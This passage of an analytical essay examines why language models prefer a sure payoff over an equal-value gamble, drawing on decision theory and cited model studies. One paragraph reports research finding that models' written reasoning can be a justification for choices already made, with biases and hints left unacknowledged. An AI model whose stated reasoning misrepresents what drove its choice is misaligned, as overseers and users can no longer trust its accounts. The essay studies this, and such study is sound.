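If the first flip pays 0, the coin flip's average is 0, which is less than the sure option's 1. The learner switches to the sure option and never flips again, so the low average is never corrected. If the first flip pays 2, the learner keeps flipping. Two zeros in a row would then lower the average to 2/3, and the learner would stop flipping.

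The learner is still flipping after n flips only if zeros have never outnumbered twos along the way. The probability of this is

C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the n flips, with n/2 rounded down if n is odd.

| Number of flips | Learners still flipping |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 24.6% |
| 100 | 8.0% |

The share of learners that favour the coin flip keeps falling towards zero, although both options pay the same on average. This happens because a learner that overestimates the coin flip after good luck keeps taking it and soon corrects the mistake, while one that underestimates it after bad luck stops taking it and never sees the results that would correct the mistake. If learners could also see the flips they didn't take, the bias would disappear and about half of them would favour the coin flip at any given time.

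The same arithmetic applies to losses. Given a sure loss of 1 or a coin flip between losing 0 and losing 2, the learner ends up taking the sure loss. People tend to prefer the sure option for gains but the gamble for losses (the reflection effect), so a model that took the sure option for both would be better explained by this arithmetic than by copying people's choices.

Something like this may happen in language models, but that is only a hypothesis. The most similar part of post-training is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes replies, receives a reward for each one and becomes more likely to write the kinds that scored well. Suppose a bold guess gets either full marks or nothing, while a hedged answer reliably gets half marks. A few unlucky guesses early on could make bold answers rare, and the model would then have few chances to learn that they score just as well on average.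 It might also learn a general preference for safe options.

Other features of training don't fit this explanation well. A base model learns from a fixed collection of text, so it can't stop sampling the parts that went badly. In reinforcement learning, developers typically collect many replies to each prompt and change the model gradually, so a single bad draw doesn't stop the model from trying that option again. In the simplest methods, the expected change in the gap between two options' scores is zero whenever their average rewards are equal, however much one option's reward varies.

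The learner in the example has to discover the coin flip's payoffs, but a model in the token game reads the probabilities in its prompt. For the hot stove effect to explain why the model chooses the sure 10, an aversion to variable rewards during training would also have to carry over to variable payoffs described in words.

Researchers could test this on a small base model. They would train one copy on repeated choices between a sure reward and a variable one with the same average, using only the payoff of the option it picked. They would train a second copy on the same choices, using the payoffs of both options. They would then give both copies new choices between sure and variable rewards with equal expected values, stating the probabilities and changing the amounts. If only the first copy preferred the sure option, the hot stove effect would be a serious candidate explanation.

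## Whether reasoning itself favours the certain option

The remaining explanation is that models reason their way to the certain option. They work out that a sure 10 tokens and a coin flip for 20 are worth the same on average, then take the sure 10 because it avoids risk without lowering the average payoff. If so, models should take the sure option more often when they reason first, and there should be an argument for certainty good enough to persuade a capable reasoner.

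### What better calculation changes

Models trained to reason follow expected value more closely than conversational models do. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same three pairs of options, both as gains and as losses. They compared the answers with those of a hypothetical chooser that always takes the option with the higher expected value. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models, below 0.5 for the conversational models and 0.14 for people. The figure for people is probably low because the researchers picked choices in which people tend to depart from expected value.

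Changing the order of the options or turning gains into losses made little difference to the reasoning models but a large difference to the conversational ones. To find out why, the researchers compared open models from the same families. They estimated how decisive each model was, on a scale from 0.01 (choosing almost at random) to 1,000 (always taking the option that the fitted formula values more):

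| Model | Decisiveness for gains | Decisiveness for losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, conversational | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematical | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3 30B, conversational | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B, conversational | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In every model family, the version trained for mathematical reasoning was much more decisive, and the researchers conclude that this training is the key difference. But according to the paper's appendix, the conversational version of Olmo started from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version, which was already very decisive. Later conversational training must have made the model less consistent, so it isn't enough for a model to have learned mathematical reasoning at some point.

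Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them away again. The prompts asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a model could write its choice before doing any mathematics.

None of the three pairs was a tie, and only one included a sure option, 3,500 for certain against an 80% chance of 5,000. The fitted formulas show that such choices reveal little about ties. The estimates for GPT-5.1 describe a slightly risk-averse chooser, with an exponent of 0.87 for the value of money, while those for Olmo's reasoning version describe a risk-seeking one, with an exponent of 1.33. Both sets of estimates predict the choice with the higher expected value in all three pairs. But for a tie between a sure 10 and a coin flip for 20, GPT-5.1's estimates predict the sure 10 and Olmo's predict the coin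 flip. Mathematical training could therefore make models agree whenever one option has the higher expected value without making them agree at ties.

Mikaelson and colleagues found a similar move towards expected value over time. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the average certainty equivalent for a coin flip between 20 tokens and nothing was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. These averages approach 9.5, the value for a model that takes the sure option when the expected values are equal. If better calculation had removed every preference for certainty, they would have approached 10, the coin flip's expected value.

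Poor arithmetic explains few of the older models' failures to choose the higher expected value. The researchers collected 13,538 replies in which a model had not chosen the higher expected value, mostly in realistic scenarios. Two AI judges classified the replies without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. Most models had stated an expected value in at least 93% of their replies in this set. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 (62%), GPT-4o (52%) and Llama 3.3 (31%). Miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's deviations, except for the GLM models, where it reached 11%.

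Older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often based their choice on the scenario rather than the expected values, while newer models often ignored the scenario. Among replies that chose the higher expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

The published breakdown of these reasons leaves out ties, which makes sense because no choice at a tie can depart from expected value. But expected value alone also gives a model no basis for choosing between tied options, so better calculation helps it identify the tie without helping it choose.

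Calculation can also change which options are tied, as in the pension fund scenario. In 82 replies, most of them about that scenario, models used a formula specific to the situation, such as the average wealth after ten years of compound growth.

### What models write when the values are equal

The clearest written reasoning about a tie comes from Payne's test in mathematical notation, in which o3 and GPT-4o always took the certain option when they had to pick one. In a published example, o3 calculated the three values, noted that all the options were optimal and wrote, "A natural tie-breaker is to select the risk-free option."

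o3 didn't explain why the certain option was the natural choice. The prompt defined the value of an outcome as the number of points, so o3couldn't argue that each extra point is worth less than the one before. The certain option was also first on the list, and many computer programs return the first of several equally good options. Running the same prompt with the certain option last would show whether o3 was following that convention.

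When the options were set in a story, o3 didn't always choose the certain one after finding that their expected values were equal. In one military scenario, it calculated the same expected value for all three options and chose to send forces, on the grounds that this would deter the other side. In another, it again calculated three equal values but chose to negotiate, giving risk as the deciding factor.

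Models also take the sure option without recognising the tie. In Payne's trade-route scenario, they calculated expected values in only 20% to 23% of replies, depending on which AI judge classified them, but took the sure option in about 85%. They must therefore have chosen the sure option without calculating expected values in at least six in ten replies. In a published example, Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the riskier options as too likely to fail and never compared the expected values.

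A better test would compare a model's direct answers with its reasoned ones. The closest evidence comes from the series of OpenAI models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested both ways. GPT-5.6's certainty equivalent of 9.49 is an average that includes prompts asking for an immediate answer. If its direct answers averaged 10, the expected value, its reasoned ones would have to average about 9. That would reverse the pattern in earlier models, whose reasoned answers were closer to expected value. GPT-5.6 therefore probably takes the sure 10 even when it writes no reasoning. It could have learned to do this from earlier training on reasoning, but it doesn't seem to need to reason through the choice each time.

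In smaller models, reasoning can strengthen other tie-breakers, such as the order of the options. Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their thinking before choosing a portfolio. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the score bonus for the first option from 0.17 to 2.63, so an otherwise indifferent model would pick that option 93% of the time instead of 54%. Qwen3 8B switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. Reasoning generally made choices more decisive, but its effect on risk aversion was mixed.

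The reasons a model writes down may also not be the real causes of its choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which action models favoured as they reasoned through 1,276 decisions. In the median case, the preferred action stopped changing 49% of the way through the text, so the model may have written much of the rest to justify a choice it had already made. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models defended biased answers without mentioning the bias. Reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

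So when o3 writes that certainty is a natural tie-breaker, it might be describing a preference acquired in some other way. Researchers could test this by stopping a model just after it finds that the values are equal, inserting a statement that the natural tie-breaker is the option with the highest possible payoff, and letting the model continue. If it still took the sure option, the sentence it usually writes about risk probably doesn't cause that choice.

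We can ask whether a stated reason for a choice is a good one even if we can't tell whether it caused the choice. A sound argument for taking the sure option when expected values are equal would help explain why models from different companies make the same choice, because each could have found it independently.

### Extra money is worth less

For most people, an extra $100 matters less the more money they have. For them, a sure amount is therefore better than a gamble with the same expected value in dollars, and choosing it doesn't require a tie-breaker.

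Suppose someone has $10,000 and values wealth by its logarithm, a common choice in economics. For this person, the certainty equivalent of a coin flip for $0 or $100 is

√(10,000 × 10,100) − 10,000 ≈ $49.88

The risk premium is about 12 cents, roughly the variance divided by twice the person's wealth (2,500 / 20,000 = 0.125). In a price list with steps of $1, this person would take a sure $50 over the coin flip but prefer the coin flip to a sure $49. Someone who uses certainty only to break ties would make the same choices.

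This argument gives a good reason to take the sure option when the payoffs are money. It also predicts more caution at higher stakes, which fits the rise in GPT-5.6 Sol's risk premium from about zero at $10 to about 8% at $10 million. Someone with logarithmic utility and about $6 million would have similar premiums. The prompt didn't give the model any wealth, so this only describes its choices, but it shows that one ordinary utility function could produce both premiums.

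Logarithmic utility can't explain Claude Sonnet 5's choices in the same way. The model's premium was about 24% for the $10 million gamble, which paid either $5 million or $15 million. Even someone with logarithmic utility who started with nothing would have a premium of only about 13%.

The declining value of extra money can also explain only a limited amount of caution about small sums, as the economist Matthew Rabin showed in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000). Suppose someone would turn down a coin flip to win $110 or lose $100, however rich they were. The $110 they could win must then be worth less to them than the $100 they could lose. Since each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom.

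The same must be true of the next $210, and the one after that. If the person became $21,000 richer, the value of an extra dollar would fall by this factor a hundred times, to less than a ten-thousandth of its original value:

(10/11)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00007

Rabin proved that someone like this would also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any amount, however large. Almost nobody is that cautious, so people who turn down the smaller bet must have some other reason.

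We can apply the same reasoning to Claude Sonnet 5, which treated a coin flip for $5 or $15 as worth about $9. Compared with a sure $9, the flip means losing $4 or gaining $6. If Sonnet valued the flip this way at every level of wealth, an extra dollar would lose at least a third of its value with every $10 gained. After a gain of $100, it would be worth less than 2% of its original value. This isn't a believable account of how anyone values money. The declining value of money can explain why a model takes the sure option at a tie, but not why it would give up 10% of the expected value when the stakes are this small.

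### The stated odds may be wrong

Doubt about whether the coin is fair does not by itself give a model a reason to prefer the sure option. If the true chance of winning is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, the overall chance is still 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 50%. A single flip for 100 tokens therefore still has an expected value of 50 and a variance of 2,500.

The errors are a reason to prefer the sure option only if they tend to make the gamble look better than it is. This often happens. Someone selling an investment has a reason to overstate its chances, and an adviser who picks the best-looking of 20 investments will tend to pick one whose estimate is too optimistic. Decision analysts call this second effect the *optimizer's curse*. A sure payment isn't overestimated in these ways if its value is known exactly.

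A chooser who doubts a gamble's stated odds should lower their estimate of its value. If they think a gamble with a stated value of 50 is probably worth only 47, it isn't tied with a sure 50, and they should also take a sure 48 over it. A chooser who takes a sure 50 but prefers the gamble to a sure 49.99 can't have much doubt about the odds.

The probability of the sure option can be overstated too. A stated chance of 100% can only be too high, while a stated chance of 50% may be wrong in either direction. If there is a 2% risk that the sure 50 never arrives, its expected value is 49 and the coin flip is better. If the same risk applies to both payments, both options are worth 49 and the tie remains.

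Some choosers dislike unknown odds even when they have no reason to think the odds are bad. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3 4B either a 50% chance of a prize or an unknown chance of the same prize. With reasoning switched on, the model showed a substantial preference for the known chance. One theory is that the chooser assumes the worst plausible odds. If those were 45%, a coin flip for 100 would be worth only 45, and the chooser would take a sure 46 instead.

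In the token game, the prompt states the odds as part of the rules, there is no seller, and nobody has selected the gamble from a larger set. Doubting the 50% would mean rejecting a premise of the question. A model could still carry over a habit of caution from real decisions, where doubting the stated odds often makes sense.

### Choosing on someone else's behalf

An assistant usually makes decisions with other people's money. If it doesn't know how they feel about risk, it might choose the option they are least likely to object to.

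Philosophers disagree about how much risk to take when choosing for others. Johanna Thoma (2023), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, reviews several possible answers. We might be free to use any reasonable attitude to risk, or we might have to use one particular attitude or that of the person affected. Lara Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that when we don't know the person's attitude, we should assume the most risk-averse one that is still reasonable.

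Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán apply the question to AI in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024). In their view, an AI agent that acts as the user's representative should copy the user's attitude to risk, but if the agent is more like a standard product, its developer may need to limit the risks it takes for any user.

For an ordinary tie between gains, the argument from likely objections supports the sure option. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem, 84% of people took the sure gain, so an assistant that took it for everyone would go against the choice of only 16%. But when the options were losses, 69% preferred the gamble, so the same argument favours gambling. The argument therefore supports the human pattern of taking sure gains and gambling on losses, rather than a general rule of taking the sure option.

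Who bears the risk also matters. Suppose an assistant takes 10,000 separate coin flips for 0 or 100 tokens. If they are all for one customer, the average payoff will almost certainly be between 48 and 52, so the risk hardly matters. If each flip is for a different customer, the average is just as steady, but about 5,000 customers get nothing, which an assistant would overlook if it considered only the average.

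Buchak's principle applies even when the gamble has the higher average payoff. If a reasonable person might prefer a sure 8 tokens to a coin flip for 20, then under the principle we should take the 8 for a stranger. This resembles how Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 chose for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, considered the sure option only when its average payoff was at least as high as the gamble's. We could defend this as a compromise, in which the assistant gets its user the highest average payoff and uses the user's likely dislike of risk to choose between options with equal averages.

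But GPT-5.6 Sol made the same choices when the tokens were for itself or another AI. A human user's possible objections aren't a reason for those choices. At most, the model could have learned a rule for serving people and applied it everywhere.

### A fixed rule is predictable

If a model picks at random whenever two options are equal, nobody can predict which one it will choose. With a fixed rule, a company can test the rule once, predict later choices and notice if the model's behaviour changes.

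This is a good reason to have some rule, but "always take the gamble" is just as predictable as "always take the sure option".

With the sure option, a user can predict the result as well as the choice. A user who gets a sure 10 tokens can plan to spend them today. Whether this helps depends on what the user needs. Someone who owes 10 tokens can pay with the sure option, but someone who owes 15 can pay only by winning the coin flip. A rule of choosing the sure option for all users would have to assume that needs of the first kind are more common.

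There is also a small mathematical reason to prefer the least variable option over the most variable one. Consider all gambles that pay 10/p tokens with probability p and otherwise nothing. Each has an expected value of 10 and a variance of 100 × (1/p − 1). When p is 1, the payment is certain and the variance is 0. As p gets smaller, the variance grows without limit, so no gamble has the highest variance. A model choosing among all these gambles could therefore always take the least variable one, but could not take the most variable one because none exists. This doesn't matter when there are only two options, but it might make choosing certainty a more natural general rule.

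### Tokens, utility and Buchak's theory

The arguments depend heavily on what the payoffs are. The table shows how well each argument supports the sure option when the choice is between gains of equal expected value.

| Argument | Money | Abstract tokens | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra units are worth less | good reason | only if tokens work like money | no reason |
| The stated odds may be wrong | only if errors flatter the gamble | same | same |
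| The user might object to the gamble | good reason | weak reason | depends on the theory of risk |
| A fixed rule is predictable | reason for some rule | same | same |

If the payoffs are in units of utility, the declining value of money no longer matters. Twenty units are by definition twice as far above zero as 10. In expected utility theory, utility also includes a person's attitude to risk, because economists infer it from the person's choices between gambles. Someone who maximises expected utility must therefore be indifferent between a sure 10 units and a coin flip for 20 or nothing.

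Buchak disagrees that a rational person must be indifferent. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that people can differ in how much they value each outcome, how likely they think it is, and how they weigh the worse possibilities against the better ones. Two people with the same values and beliefs could therefore choose differently, because one cares more about guaranteeing a decent result and the other more about the chance of a great one.

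Her theory is called *risk-weighted expected utility*. For a gamble with two outcomes, its value is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. The formula starts with what the person is sure to get and adds a weighted share of the possible improvement. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², as in the earlier example, a coin flip for 20 units or nothing is worth only 5 units, so the person prefers a sure 10.

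Preferring the certain option can be reasonable even when every unit of value counts equally. Suppose someone wants a book and a pair of gloves, and having one doesn't change the value of the other. They can choose a coin flip that decides which of the two they get, or one that gives them both or neither. If each item is worth 10 units, the first coin flip guarantees 10 units and the second gives 20 or nothing. Expected utility theory requires indifference between them. Buchak's theory allows the person to prefer being sure of getting something, which doesn't seem irrational, since they will face the outcome of one coin flip and not the average of many.

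Defenders of expected utility can reply that the outcomes should include disappointment. Ending up with nothing may be especially disappointing after turning down a guaranteed item. If we count that disappointment, the outcome is worth less than zero and the options aren't tied. Buchak's supporters can answer that someone might care about the risk without expecting to feel disappointed. They can also object that expected utility theory could fit almost any choice if we may always add a feeling to the outcomes.

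A more serious objection is that risk-weighted choosers can fail to follow their own plans. Suppose someone's risk function is r(p) = p². They have an 89% chance of receiving 100 units. In the other 11% of cases, they choose between a sure 100 units and a gamble that gives them a 10/11 chance of 200 units and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

In advance, planning to take the sure option guarantees 100 units. Planning to gamble gives a 1% chance of nothing, an 89% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 200. For three outcomes, the formula adds each possible improvement in turn:

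0 + 0.99² × 100 + 0.10² × 100 = 99.01

The person therefore plans to take the sure 100. But if they reach the choice, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 200 ≈ 165 units, so they change their mind, although they have learned nothing they hadn't planned for. They would even pay a little in advance to stop themselves from gambling. Someone who maximises expected utility would plan to gamble and then do it.

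Buchak's defenders can say that the person should foresee the change of mind or stick to the original plan. Critics see the conflict as a sign that following the theory isn't rational. They disagree about whether it makes sense to care how risky a plan is as a whole, even after some of the risk has passed.

A very slight version of the attitude Buchak describes would look like tie-breaking. If r(p) = p^1.01, the coin flip for 20 units is worth about 9.93, so the person takes a sure 10 but prefers the gamble to a sure 9. However, the theory doesn't require this attitude. It also allows r(p) = p, which leads to indifference, and functions that put more weight on the better outcome, which lead to choosing the gamble. So even if Buchak is right, a model can't get from equal utilities to the sure 10 by logic alone, without already having some attitude to risk.
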